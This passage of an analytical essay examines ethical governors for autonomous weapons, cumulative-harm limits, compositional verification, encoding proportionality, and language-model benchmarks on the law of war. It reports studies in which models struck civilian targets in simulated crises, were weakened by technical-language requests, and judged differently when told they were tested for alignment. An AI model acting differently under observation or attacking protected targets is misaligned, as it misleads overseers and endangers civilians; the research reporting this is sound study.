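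(60 + 120) / 2 = 90 degrees

and a hospital lies at 90 degrees.

The average fails here because the permissible bearings are not a convex set: the hospital leaves a gap in the middle. In a convex set, any value between two permissible values is also permissible, so averaging is safe. Speeds below a limit form a convex set, for example, so the average of two legal speeds is legal. Testing can easily miss the problem with bearings, because it depends on the weights. If the hospital extends from 85 to 95 degrees, the robot fires at it only when the weight on the first behaviour is between about 0.42 and 0.58. An engineer who tried a weight of 0.7 would get a bearing of 78 degrees and see nothing wrong.

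Few engineers would average two aiming directions, but permissible responses can also combine into an impermissible shot without averaging. Suppose one behaviour controls a vehicle's gun and another steers the vehicle. The vehicle faces north, and the gun points 60 degrees to the right, at a lawful target. If the steering behaviour turns the vehicle 30 degrees to the right just before the gun fires, and the gun turns with it, the shot goes towards the hospital. Selecting one permissible response ensures a permissible shot only if that response controls everything that affects the shot.

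Arkin's governor checks the combined action, so it would catch the blended shot if its map showed the hospital at 90 degrees. For the turning vehicle, it would also need to receive the steering command. But if the governor substitutes the null response, the robot takes neither of the two permissible shots. A coordination function that selected one of them would have avoided the problem and still allowed a shot, with the governor as a backup.

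### Ten attacks that are each acceptable

Suppose an aircraft attacks a convoy of ten lorries, one at a time. Each attack has an expected toll of one civilian death, and the governor allows one expected death per lorry. Expected values add up, so the ten attacks together have an expected toll of ten. The commander would have accepted at most four expected deaths to destroy the whole convoy in a single strike.

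The commander can consistently accept one death for each of ten lorries but not ten for the convoy, because military value does not always add up as deaths do. If the first three wrecks block the road, the last seven attacks achieve much less, but each is still expected to cause one death. A governor that reassessed the value of each remaining lorry might block the later attacks, while one that used the same necessity level throughout would allow them all.

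As Arkin and colleagues describe it, the governor recomputes its evidence each time the behaviours propose a response, and its procedure has no step that adds the harm from earlier attacks. The ethical adaptor carries a total from one attack to the next, but correctly estimated harm adds nothing to it unless an operator criticises the robot. Even if the adaptor counted every death, ten deaths would add only 7.5 points out of a maximum of 100 under the simulated helicopter mission's settings.

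The simplest remedy is a limit on cumulative harm. Let H be the expected deaths from the attacks so far, h the expected deaths from the next attack and B the limit. The governor allows the next attack only if

H + h ≤ B

With B = 4, the governor allows four attacks on the convoy and refuses the fifth. The total of estimated deaths starts at zero, and no permitted attack can take it above B, so it never exceeds B. Actual deaths still can. If attacks kill twice as many people as the governor estimates, the four permitted attacks will kill about eight.

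Somebody also has to decide which attacks to count together and when the total resets. If it resets every morning, the aircraft can destroy all ten lorries in three days. The test for each individual attack must also still apply, or the robot can use up the limit on trivial targets.

A sequence of permissible moves can also go wrong without harm accumulating along the way. In the grid world that Dennis and colleagues used for their proofs, the robot's first move always took it to a far corner, the safe square closest to its goal. When both "humans" later moved towards the hole at once, the hole lay between the robot and one of them. Dennis and colleagues note that the outcome would have been different if the robot had chosen at random among several safe squares. A limit on cumulative harm would not have prevented this, because the first move harmed nobody. The check would have had to look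 further ahead, as shields do.

### Judging whole trajectories

Batzorig and colleagues argue that governors judge individual actions or short plans, when they should judge the whole trajectory, meaning the sequence of situations and actions over time. In their framework, each norm has a function φ_i that is negative when the machine violates the norm and otherwise zero or positive. The violation at time t is

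Ψ_t = Σ α_i max(0, −φ_i)

where α_i is the weight of norm i. The running total, which they call "mechanical guilt", is

G_T = Σ γ^t Ψ_t

where the sum runs from time 0 to time T. The discount factor γ is greater than 0 and at most 1.

This total does not catch the ten attacks by itself. If the only norm is that no attack may have an expected toll above one death, every attack satisfies it, so every Ψ_t is zero and G_T is zero after all ten. Adding up violations is different from adding up harm. To catch the sequence, engineers would have to write a norm about the running harm, such as

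φ = 4 − (expected deaths so far, including this attack)

which falls to −1 at the fifth attack. This is the cumulative limit again, except that the filter weighs the violation against other considerations instead of forbidding the attack.

The discount factor is also awkward for a weapon. With γ = 0.9, a violation at the tenth step counts 39 per cent as much as the same violation at the first. Although discounting makes some sense for uncertain predictions, it makes no sense for a record of people already killed. Designers can avoid discounting by setting γ to 1.

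Batzorig and colleagues prove three results. First, if every norm has a positive weight, Ψ is zero exactly when the machine satisfies every norm. Second, if the set of possible actions is closed and bounded and the norm functions vary continuously with the action, a best correction always exists, though it may still violate a norm. Third, if the machine follows the best possible policy for its objective, giving violations more weight never increases the expected running total, though the total need not fall to zero. The proofs assume that people have already specified the right norms.

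The framework also has a planning version, which predicts several steps ahead and subtracts the weighted violations from the expected task reward. This version might have steered the robot in the grid world away from the far corner, if it looked far enough ahead and predicted how the "humans" would move.

### Several weapons acting together

Suppose a town has two bridges, and both carry enemy supplies and fleeing civilians. Destroying either bridge is permissible because civilians can still flee over the other, but destroying both traps them. If two drones are about to attack different bridges at the same moment, each drone's governor detects that the other bridge is intact and allows the attack.

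Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, analyse an abstract case with the same structure. If 1 means that a drone strikes and 0 that it holds fire, only the combination (1,1) is unsafe. A central shield could allow the other three combinations, but it would need a link to both drones. If each drone may do only what is safe whatever the other does, neither can ever strike.

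The proposed solution is a contract that gives each machine an obligation. If the second drone's obligation is always to hold fire, the first can rely on this and strike. If two machines rely on each other's obligations, the proof could be circular, so the method checks all the obligations together before certifying any. Each machine then carries its own list of allowed actions and needs no central controller during the mission, which is useful when an enemy jams communications.

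The proof holds only if the model is finite and captures everything relevant to safety, and if the obligations together imply the overall safety rule. Adalat and colleagues tested the method in six simulated environments. In a war, the contract might also be too rigid. If the enemy shoots down the first drone before it strikes, the second must still spare its bridge unless it can switch to another certified contract.

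Cumulative limits raise the same difficulty. If ten drones each have a limit of four expected deaths, and each attacks one lorry with one expected death, no drone reaches its limit, but the expected total is ten deaths. Dividing a single limit of four equally gives each drone 0.4, which blocks every attack. A commander could instead allow four drones one expected death each, but the other six could not attack these lorries. With a shared total, any drone could use what remained of the limit, but the drones would need a communications link.

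The four-machine simulation by Batzorig and colleagues suggests that individual checks can achieve little. Checking each machine against its own norms reduced near-collisions only from 18.7 to 17.9 per cent of time steps. Adding norms for each pair of machines reduced them to 3.1 per cent, and a norm for the whole group reduced them slightly further. The individual norms did not cover distances between machines, so their failure is unsurprising, but a governor that has information only about its own weapon has the same limitation. Batzorig and colleagues leave open how machines should divide responsibility for the shared norms.

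*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves a general version of the problem with a minimal example. One agent has capability u_1 and another has u_2. Neither agent can reach a forbidden capability f alone, but they can by combining their capabilities. For example, one drone might locate people by their phone signals but carry no weapon, while another can strike any coordinates it receives but cannot find people. Together they can kill people based on phone signals alone, which their orders might forbid.

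Spera concludes that checking components individually and then combining them gives no formal guarantee about the whole system, however carefully engineers design them. This is right if engineers check only the components, but proofs that also cover how the components interact could still provide one.

### Verifying the parts and their connections

Compositional verification is meant to provide such proofs. In its assume-guarantee form, engineers show that each component delivers a result (the guarantee) as long as its inputs and surroundings meet certain conditions (the assumptions). They then show that the guarantees of some components satisfy the assumptions of others, and that the guarantees together imply the desired property of the whole system.

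*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to a simulated car with automatic emergency braking. One contract requires the perception system to estimate the distance to the car in front to within a given error. A second requires the controller to brake fully if that distance falls below a danger threshold, and a third requires full braking to reduce the speed by a given amount. If all three contracts hold, and the numbers in them are compatible, the car does not hit the one in front.

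The perception system takes the median of readings from a radar, a laser and a camera that uses machine learning. The radar's maker guarantees its accuracy if the car in front is wide enough, and the laser's maker guarantees its accuracy if there is no rain or snow. When both conditions hold, at least two of the three readings are accurate, so the median is accurate even if the camera's is wrong. Vin and colleagues could therefore prove the perception contract for those conditions and use their simulations to test the others. This gave stronger probabilistic guarantees than testing the whole system with the same amount of computation. If engineers change one component but its contract stays the same, they only have to recheck that component.

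Applied to Arkin's robot, the method would find the fault in the first example before anyone deployed the robot. The coordination function's contract would assume that every incoming response is permissible and guarantee that the outgoing action is permissible too. A function that averages bearings fails this contract, because bearings of 60 and 120 degrees are both permissible but their average, 90, is not. To catch the ten attacks, engineers would have to include a limit on cumulative harm in the property they prove.

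Contracts can also fail at the connections between components. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) warns that contracts are insufficient if the interfaces do not preserve the meaning of the information passing through them. Suppose a weapon's camera software correctly reports a farmer guarding his sheep as an "armed person", and the governor treats this as "enemy combatant". The weapon may then kill the farmer even if both components satisfy their own contracts.

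The perception contract would be the hardest to establish. If three contracts each fail in at most 1 per cent of cases, all three hold in at least 97 per cent, but someone must first justify the 1 per cent figure. Vin and colleagues could rely on manufacturers' guarantees about distance sensors and on a model of the car's surroundings. A guarantee that a camera can recognise combatants would have to hold even when enemies disguise themselves to fool the camera.

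### A test of the whole system

The two examples show that permissible parts can produce an impermissible whole, but not how often this would happen in a well-designed weapon. To find out, engineers could run the same simulated missions with constrained behaviours alone, then with a governor that checks each action, and then with a governor that also limits cumulative harm. They would need to test each arrangement in two versions, one that selects responses and one that blends them. The robots should have perfect information about their targets at first, so that any wrongful attack would come from the rules or from how the parts combine.

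Military lawyers could assess each attack, and then each mission as a whole, without knowing which arrangement they were judging. They would also have to count the lawful attacks the robot refused, since a robot that never fires would otherwise get a perfect score. If an arrangement produced no failures in 3,000 independent, randomly chosen missions, engineers could be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate was below about one in 1,000 for missions of that kind. They could then repeat the missions with several weapons and with interrupted communications.

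We cannot answer this question from Arkin's published trials, because they used unconstrained behaviours. Batzorig and colleagues call for large-scale trials on physical robots to compare their filter with ethical governors and other methods. If constrained behaviours, with a coordination function that selects among them, did as well over whole missions as arrangements with a governor, Arkin's behavioural method would need much less support from a later check. If wrongful missions became rare only after engineers added a cumulative limit, every such weapon would need a component that tracks what that weapon and those around it have already done.

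## Whether the law of war can be turned into machine conditions

Military lawyers can judge a simulated attack afterwards, but an armed robot with built-in restraint has to apply the law before it fires. Constrained behaviours and the governor both need legal conditions that software can check against sensor data. Engineers have to define each condition precisely, and the weapon has to detect whether it is met. Engineers could build excellent sensors without having a usable definition of excessive harm, and the weapon could misclassify a hospital as a warehouse even if "hospital" were precisely defined.

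### Rules and standards

Legal theorists distinguish rules from standards. Lawmakers settle the content of a rule in advance, so a driver facing a speed limit of 50 kilometres per hour only has to read the speedometer. A standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, requires somebody to work out what it means on a particular road in particular weather. In the law of war, the ban on excessive civilian harm is a standard, while the ban on attacking a marked hospital is close to a rule.

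Even the hospital rule has an exception, because a hospital can lose its protection if the enemy uses it for harmful acts and ignores a warning to stop. Deciding whether that has happened takes judgement, so engineers might omit the exception and stop the weapon from attacking any marked hospital. The resulting condition is stricter than the law but much easier to check. It satisfies Arkin's condition on each behaviour, though not his design goal.

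Engineers could simplify many legal requirements by replacing them with stricter rules, but these would also prevent some lawful attacks. For proportionality, the stricter rule would forbid any attack expected to harm civilians. A navy might accept that for a weapon used on the open sea, but in a city it would rule out most attacks.

### Can a machine judge proportionality?

In a survey of attempts to program ethics into machines, Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, states that no known ethical governor could perform the inference needed to assess whether a response is proportional. The survey gives no proof. One way to test the claim is to write the judgement as a formula:

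H ≤ k × M

The proportionality rule can be written as H ≤ kM, where H is the expected number of civilian deaths, M is the expected military advantage expressed as a number, and k is the number of deaths that one unit of advantage can justify. Any computer can make this comparison. Software can also estimate H from the weapon, the building and the number of people nearby. M is harder to estimate because it depends on the commander's plan. For example, destroying a bridge may be worth far more the day before an offensive than the day after. Nobody has established a value for k.

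Arkin's governor gets its limits from a necessity table that people fill in, so it enforces their proportionality judgement and doesn't make its own. Nallur's claim is right about that design. But it also suggests that people can make proportionality judgements that machines cannot, and the evidence on how well people make them is not encouraging.

Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues, in *Unreliable protection*, tested how reliably people apply the principle. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, they asked 289 academic experts from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli officers and 960 US citizens how many civilian casualties would be acceptable in two wartime scenarios. The experts disagreed with one another, and Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian casualties than American officers did. Sulitzeanu-Kenan said the researchers had hoped the experts would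 help them find k, the coefficient in the formula above that converts military value into permitted casualties, "but they couldn't".

Such disagreement limits how well any machine can score. Suppose two experts agree on 70 attacks out of 100. A machine can match both experts on those 70 but only one on each of the other 30, so its average agreement with them cannot exceed 85 per cent. A score of 80 per cent would be close to the maximum, and nobody could say which of the machine's remaining answers were wrong.

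Researchers draw different lessons from this. *In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical follow-up to the study, proposes understanding the principle through virtue ethics, in terms of what a person of good character would do. That would make it even harder to write as a formula. Amichai Cohen of the Israel Democracy Institute would focus on what the armed force does before it decides to attack and how it investigates afterwards. Software could check parts of that process, such as whether anyone had looked for civilians within the last hour.

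A commander can also make the judgement in advance by setting a cumulative limit on expected deaths, and leave the calculation to the machine. But if the manufacturer sets a default limit, a company has in effect answered a legal question that the state should answer. In *Collaboration without over reliance*, Bruun and Goussac (2026) warn of a similar risk, that states will rely too heavily on industry to make military AI "lawful by design".

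### Arguments from logic and computability

Some critics think the obstacle is mathematical. Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, base their argument on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will stop or run for ever. No program can do this correctly in every case. If a perfect checker existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on itself, then runs for ever if the checker predicts it will stop and stops if the checker predicts it will run for ever, so either prediction would be wrong.

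In one thought experiment, a robot has to decide whether to keep a suspected saboteur in custody. She wrote the control software for a railway switch, and the robot should release her if the software can never send a train towards the workers on a closed track, and detain her otherwise. The robot can read all the code, but the software might run another program for a number of steps set by the signals it receives, and divert the train only if that program stops within those steps. To find out whether this could ever happen, the robot would have to solve the halting problem. In a military version, drones inspect the autopilots of road convoys and must destroy those with malicious software.

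The theorem is correct, but a targeting system rarely faces this kind of task. Arkin's governor evaluates a fixed set of formulas over a finite list of true-or-false statements, so its calculation always finishes. Englert and colleagues accept that the problem cases may be rare, and they do not claim that a human guard would do better with the same code.

One recommended remedy is to require manufacturers to supply a computer-checkable proof that their software meets its specification. A drone that treated a missing proof as grounds for attack would destroy some harmless convoys, while one that attacked only with a proof of malice would spare some dangerous ones. The theorem rules out a machine that always tells harmless convoys from dangerous ones, but a machine can still avoid one kind of error entirely by accepting more of the other. That trade-off is often acceptable for a weapon whose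 designers mainly want to prevent unlawful killing.

A more practical problem, Nallur reports, is that even simple contradictions in the rules or the situation made it hard to guarantee how early governors written in formal logic would behave. In classical logic, any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so a system that receives one report that a building is a school and another that it is not could derive permission to attack it. Engineers can prevent this by making the weapon hold fire when reports about a protected object conflict.

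### Recognising who may be attacked

Precise conditions do not help if the weapon misperceives the facts. Suppose that each attack carries a 5 per cent chance of misidentification and that the errors are independent. The chance of at least one error in 20 attacks is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

or about 64 per cent. To reduce it to 5 per cent, engineers would have to cut the error rate to about 0.26 per cent, or one attack in 390. The same arithmetic applies to soldiers, so it does not count against machines as such. But a weapon that attacks more often than the soldiers it replaces needs a lower error rate just to cause the same number of wrongful attacks.

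Errors by a single piece of software are unlikely to be independent. If it mistakes a type of farm vehicle for a rocket launcher, it may do so all day. In the extreme case, 19 missions out of 20 contain no errors and the other is a massacre, with 20 wrongful attacks. The average is still one error per mission, although the chance of any error on a given mission falls to 5 per cent.

A certainty threshold protects civilians only if the system is right as often as its certainties indicate, and this calibration can fail when the surroundings change. Suppose a system flags 95 per cent of combatants and, by mistake, 5 per cent of civilians. In trials with equal numbers of each, 95 per cent of the people it flags are combatants, so its engineers assign a certainty of 0.95 to each flag. The army sends it to a town with 100 combatants and 1,900 civilians. It flags 95 combatants and 95 civilians,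 so only half of its flags are correct, although each has a certainty of 0.95. Engineers can correct for this if they know how many combatants are in the town, but in a civil war they may have little idea.

An enemy can also cause errors on purpose. Soldiers can dress as civilians, build decoys or paint vehicles with patterns that confuse the software, and a trick that fools one weapon will probably fool every other weapon with the same software. An enemy who wants to discredit an army may even try to make its weapons kill civilians. A low error rate in trials where nobody tries to deceive the weapon is therefore weak evidence of a low error rate in combat.

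Surrender partly depends on communication. The law protects soldiers who clearly express an intention to surrender, provided they do nothing hostile and do not try to escape. A camera can often detect an attack or an escape, but expressing an intention depends on signs that both sides understand. Wounded soldiers are difficult to identify because a figure lying still on a thermal camera may be a soldier too badly hurt to fight, whom the law protects, or a sleeping soldier, whom it does not. Engineers could make the weapon spare every motionless person, but snipers would soon exploit this by lying still.

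Civilians who take part in the fighting lose their protection from attack only while they are participating directly. This condition is hard to state precisely and hard for a machine to detect. Under ICRC guidance from 2009, it depends on whether the act is likely to cause enough harm, whether it would cause that harm directly, and whether its purpose is to support one side against the other. A man digging beside a road at night may be planting a bomb or repairing a drain. If he did plant a bomb, he may be protected again once he has gone home. Deciding what counts as enough harm takes judgment, and the man's purpose may not be visible.

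No single recognition program could handle evidence this varied. Dennis and Fisher propose a separate reasoning component for each ethically relevant feature of a situation, and a central arbiter that makes the decision.

### Minimally-just AI

If the full law is too hard to encode, engineers could encode only the clearest prohibitions. Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott, who work on autonomous systems and military ethics in Australia, propose this in *The Humanitarian Imperative for Minimally-Just AI in Weapons* (2021). A minimally-just weapon would recognise protected persons and objects, such as a surrendering soldier or a building marked with a red cross, and would not attack them. They contrast it with a "maximally-just" machine, which would also have to determine what it may lawfully attack.

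The proposal avoids proportionality and suits weapons that people aim. A missile's image recogniser could abort the strike if the camera found a red cross on the target's roof. Because the recogniser can only stop attacks, a failure to spot the emblem leaves the building no worse off than with an ordinary missile. Marked buildings could be worse off if commanders took less care because they trusted the recogniser. But if it stops 80 per cent of strikes on marked hospitals, commanders would have to order more than five times as many such strikes before more hospitals were hit.

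One objection is that an enemy can paint red crosses on ammunition lorries. This is illegal, but it would work against every weapon that obeyed the emblem without exception. Letting a person override the recogniser would solve that problem, but it would also bring back the human errors the recogniser was meant to prevent. A more serious limitation is that most civilians carry no emblem. A family fleeing in a car would depend on the weapon's ability to recognise civilians in general, which is the hard problem the proposal was supposed to avoid.

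Opponents of autonomous weapons may also worry that a modest safeguard will make these weapons look acceptable. That worry is a good reason not to remove human supervision just because a weapon has minimally-just AI, but it is a weak argument for leaving the recogniser out of a missile that the military will fire anyway.

### DARPA's ASIMOV programme

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) is looking for ways to measure how hard these judgements are. Its *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024) invited proposals in January 2024. According to DARPA's *ASIMOV* page, the programme aims to develop benchmarks for how ethically difficult a proposed use of autonomy is and how ready a system is to perform in it. In December 2024, DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts, each for a different approach. The company COVAR received $8 million,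 according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*.

Measuring difficulty separately is sensible, since a weapon might be ready to hunt submarines but not to guard a checkpoint. The benchmarks will be easiest to build for conditions that depend on checkable facts. A benchmark for proportionality would need correct answers to score against, and the experts in the study by Statman and colleagues could not supply them.

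### Testing language models on the laws of war

*Testing the Limits* (Shoker and Dorsey, 2026) reports that the US military used language models to help identify and prioritise targets in Iran in 2026. Researchers usually test these models with written descriptions, so the tests largely avoid the problem of perception and measure whether a model knows and applies the law.

Language models answer questions about the law of war fairly well. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions based on American military documents about the law of war, rules of engagement and professional ethics. Their average scores ranged from 81.1 to 95.4 per cent. One question describes an attack that would probably cause 15 civilian casualties and bring a significant military advantage. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the harm is not excessive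 and the unit takes feasible precautions. A model can choose this answer without deciding whether 15 casualties would be excessive, which is the decision a weapon would have to make.

Models also tend to refuse openly unlawful requests. In *From Rogue to Safe AI*, Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025) gave eight models 322 prompts that asked for violations of the ICRC's 161 rules of customary humanitarian law. Most of the models refused, although technical language and requests for computer code exposed weaknesses. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet explained its refusals most often, in 80 per cent of cases.

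In a real mission, the legal problem may be hidden among other details. In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945, with the names removed, and had them draft plans as commanders. Three AI judges scored the plans against checklists written by experts in military law. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest for compliance, at 92.0 per cent, and Llama-3.2-3B lowest, at 31.0 per cent. Developers have since released stronger models, which may score higher. The three models small enough to run on a laptop all scored below 40 per cent, which matters for weapons that have to work without a communications link. Compressing Llama-3.2-3B to save memory reduced its score to 7.5 per cent.

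Disproportionate force made up 38 per cent of the violations and attacks on protected sites 27 per cent. The small models often approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning their protected status, while the leading models were more likely to misjudge proportionality when several objectives competed. Better models therefore seem to have mastered rules such as the protection of hospitals before the standard of proportionality.

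An experiment with AI judges supports this. On 27 scenarios, five models agreed with human experts 88.9 per cent of the time on average when they used the checklists, and 71.1 per cent when they relied on their own legal judgement. They also condemned 6.2 per cent of the lawful decisions with the checklists and 20.0 per cent without them. Turning a standard into checkable items helps a machine apply it. But the people who wrote the checklists had already done much of the weighing, and other lawyers might have drawn the line between lawful and unlawful decisions differently.

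Conflicting information reduced the quality of plans more than missing information did. When Li and colleagues removed 40 per cent of the information in each scenario, the tactical quality of Opus 4.6's plans fell from 0.84 to 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they replaced the same share with contradictory reports, it fell to 0.48. Models tended to follow one report and ignore the rest, whereas Arkin's composite behaviour would have led the machine to investigate. These scores measure tactics rather than lawfulness, but a force acting on a false report can easily kill people who are not lawful targets.

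A model may also obey the law in one decision and break it later. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises in which a single model played six countries for 14 turns, with three actions per country per turn. Gemini 2.5 struck at least one civilian target in 16.7 per cent of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Llama 3.1 in 66.7 per cent. The models chose from a list of actions that named targets such as a refugee camp and a civilian hospital, so neither poor perception nor vague law can explain these strikes. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, about 1.4 per cent of a possible 252 actions, but as in the example of the 20 attacks, this low rate per decision still produced a violation in most of its simulations. All three models are now old, and they were playing governments rather than controlling weapons.

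Telling a model that it is being tested can also change the results. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, collected 12,800 judgements from 20 models about whether to start a war. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" cut the average willingness score from 20.7 to 7.3 on a scale of 100. The probability of success had the most influence on 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, while civilian casualties had the most influence on 12 with it. The experiment did not cover conduct during a war, but its results are a good reason to disguise legal tests as ordinary missions.

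Shoker and Dorsey argue that even good scores on fixed questions would not show that a military can use a model lawfully, because lawful use also depends on the data, the interface, the operators and the pace of operations. They want states to prove before deployment that the whole arrangement can work within the law.

### What would settle the question

For conditions based on checkable facts, the decisive experiment would put weapons and trained soldiers through the same field trials. Actors would surrender, lie wounded, carry farm tools and try to deceive both. If a weapon made about 1,170 independent attack decisions without a misidentification, testers could be 95 per cent confident that its error rate was below 0.26 per cent in similar conditions. Testers would have to keep inventing new deceptions so that engineers could not just train the weapon to recognise the old ones. If the weapon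 made more errors than the soldiers, Arkin's hypothesis would fail for that kind of mission, even if the weapon's rules were well written.

For proportionality, researchers would first have to find out whether experts can agree. They could repeat the study with many more scenarios and give everyone the same procedure and the same information about the commander's plan. If the experts converged, engineers could test whether a machine matched their answers in new scenarios, which would overturn Nallur's claim if it did. If the experts still disagreed as widely, no test could show that a machine's judgement was correct, and a person would have to set the limit on civilian harm.

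## Whether trained restraint holds under pressure

A soldier who can recite the legal conditions for an attack may still ignore them when exhausted, frightened or angry. Armies drill soldiers to make the right response automatic, which gave Arkin the idea of ingraining ethics in a robot's behaviours. He drew on the work of Mark Martins, a US Army lawyer who had tried to explain why soldiers with written rules of engagement still made bad decisions about when to shoot.

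### From written rules to trained principles

Martins (1994), in *Rules of Engagement for Land Forces*, argued that the Army had been following a "legislative" model. Staff officers and lawyers drafted new rules for each mission, and the Army expected soldiers to interpret them much as a business executive interprets the tax code.

Two incidents showed how this could go wrong. In October 1983, a lorry loaded with explosives drove into the US Marine compound at Beirut airport. The marines had received contradictory rules, and neither sentry had a magazine in his rifle, although the cards in their pockets called for one. One sentry managed to load but did not fire, and the bomb killed 241 people. In Somalia in 1993, a soldier shot and killed an unarmed man who was running away. The soldier said he had fired a warning shot into the dirt. A court-martial convicted him of negligent homicide, but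 the reviewing officer set the conviction aside. According to Martins, the soldier's platoon had received no training on the written rules.

Martins explained such failures by the limits of memory. People can hold only five to nine items in mind at once, and under stress they fall back on familiar patterns. A soldier who has heard one briefing on "necessity" and "proportionality" may remember nothing useful when a lorry is speeding towards him. Martins therefore proposed a training model, in which soldiers practise a few principles in realistic scenarios until these become second nature. The Army already taught soldiers to clear a jammed rifle this way, with the word SPORTS as a reminder of the six steps. For the use of force, Martins suggested RAMP:

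- Return fire with aimed fire. Soldiers may always use necessary force against a hostile act.
- Anticipate attack. Soldiers may use force first, but only if they see clear signs of hostile intent.
- Measure the amount of force, if there is time.
- Protect only human life with deadly force, along with any property the commander has designated.

Commanders could add to these principles without replacing them. For example, they could declare an enemy force hostile, and soldiers could then attack its members on sight unless they were surrendering.

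Arkin matched the legislative model to his ethical governor, which consults stored rules, and the training model to ethical behavioural control, where restraint is already part of each response. The comparison helps to explain his design, but Martins's main objection to written rules does not apply to a governor, because software can check hundreds of constraints under fire without forgetting any. His complaint about contradictory rules still applies, because badly drafted constraints could give a governor conflicting instructions like those that confused the sentries in Beirut.

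The training model also resembles behavioural control only loosely. Martins wanted soldiers to develop judgement through practice, and he quoted another writer on rules of engagement who said no description could replace the judgement of "the man on the scene". Arkin's behaviours contain only what an engineer has written into them. A machine that learned from thousands of simulated encounters would be closer to Martins's soldier, but Arkin barred opaque learning from the ethical components. Half of RAMP concerns self-defence, which matters much less to a robot unless it is protecting people.

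### Ethics training in Iraq

Martins argued from psychology and past incidents. Later evidence comes from surveys of US soldiers in Iraq. The Army's 2006 survey, which Arkin cites, included 1,320 soldiers. A second survey, of 2,195 soldiers in 2007, found almost the same rates of misconduct. A US commander then ordered ethics training for every soldier in his division.

Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, assessed the training in one brigade of about 3,500. It took only 60 to 90 minutes. Leaders showed clips from films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down* and discussed them with their immediate subordinates, who then taught their own subordinates. The researchers compared 397 soldiers who answered the 2007 survey before the training with 421 surveyed three to four months after it. The table gives the percentage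 of soldiers who reported each kind of conduct or attitude.

| | All soldiers surveyed, 2006 | All soldiers surveyed, 2007 | Brigade before training | Brigade after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulted or cursed at non-combatants | 37 | 34 | 29.7 | 20.7 |
| Damaged or destroyed property unnecessarily | 13 | 14 | 13.6 | 5.0 |
| Hit or kicked a non-combatant unnecessarily | 6 | 6 | 6.1 | 3.3 |
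| Said their unit ignored the rules of engagement | 6 | 5 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Would report mistreatment of a non-combatant | 36 | 34 | 36.0 | 58.9 |
| Would report the injury or killing of an innocent non-combatant | 44 | 41 | 41.6 | 64.4 |

The share of soldiers who had faced an ethical situation without knowing how to respond also fell, from 30.0 to 11.2 per cent, which is the kind of improvement Martins would have predicted. But the small falls in hitting or kicking and in ignoring the rules of engagement could have been due to chance, and the survey had no question about whether soldiers had killed anyone unlawfully. The study therefore gives much better evidence about property and attitudes than about the conduct Arkin wants to prevent.

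All the figures come from the soldiers' own reports. The training included the earlier survey results, so the soldiers knew which answers worried their commanders. Warner and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the change, because the survey was anonymous and took place months after the training. That is reasonable, but a soldier who has learned what counts as unnecessary damage may describe the same act differently than before the training.

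The study also had no control group, so the improvement might have come from soldiers behaving better as a deployment went on, rather than from the training. However, a separate analysis of the 2007 survey found more misconduct among soldiers who had been in Iraq longer. The brigade may also have seen less fighting in the months before the second survey, which could account for part of the improvement. The share of surveyed soldiers who had come under attack or been ambushed barely rose, from 50 per cent after three or four months in Iraq to 51 per cent after about eleven months. This is only weak evidence, because the two samples contained different people and some soldiers rarely left their base.

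Even if the training worked, it may not have ingrained restraint. Warner and colleagues attribute its success mainly to the discussions with leaders, which made the leaders' expectations clear. Soldiers may have behaved better because their sergeants were paying attention, and might have slipped back under a sergeant who did not care. The researchers did not follow the brigade long enough to find out.

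### Misconduct and the intensity of combat

Among the soldiers surveyed after the training, exposure to combat was the strongest predictor of misconduct. The researchers scored each soldier's exposure from 0 to 45 and counted unnecessary damage to property, hitting and kicking as mistreatment. After they adjusted for age, rank, mental health and other factors, each extra point of exposure multiplied the odds of mistreatment by 1.07. Soldiers who spent more than 20 hours a week outside the base averaged 19.1 points, and the others averaged 8.2. A gap of that size roughly doubles the odds:

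1.07^(19.1 − 8.2) ≈ 2.1

Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) did not predict mistreatment once the researchers accounted for combat. In *Unethical battlefield conduct reported by soldiers serving in the Iraq War*, Wilk, Bliese and colleagues (2013) similarly found that aggression, fighting and witnessing atrocities were much more closely related to misconduct than PTSD.

Warner and colleagues did not test whether training fails when the fighting is worst, and they did not report whether it helped soldiers with heavy combat exposure less than it helped others. Soldiers who fight more also tend to meet more civilians and enter more houses, so they have more opportunities for misconduct as well as more stress. Thompson and Jetly (2014) point out in *Battlefield ethics training* that taking part in or witnessing a wrongful act can itself cause lasting distress, so a link between distress and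 misconduct does not show which came first.

Laboratory studies isolate the effects of stress better, though their subjects are not in danger. Thompson and Jetly report that stress narrows attention, impairs short-term memory and makes people rely more on automatic reactions, which supports Martins's account. Lack of sleep makes people less likely to notice that a situation raises a moral question. In one study, however, tired subjects took longer over moral decisions without making worse ones. A tired soldier may therefore do fairly well when given time to think, which a sentry with three seconds does not have. Thompson and Jetly recommend putting ethical dilemmas into demanding field exercises, so that soldiers practise restraint while tired and under pressure.

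### The ICRC's research on restraint

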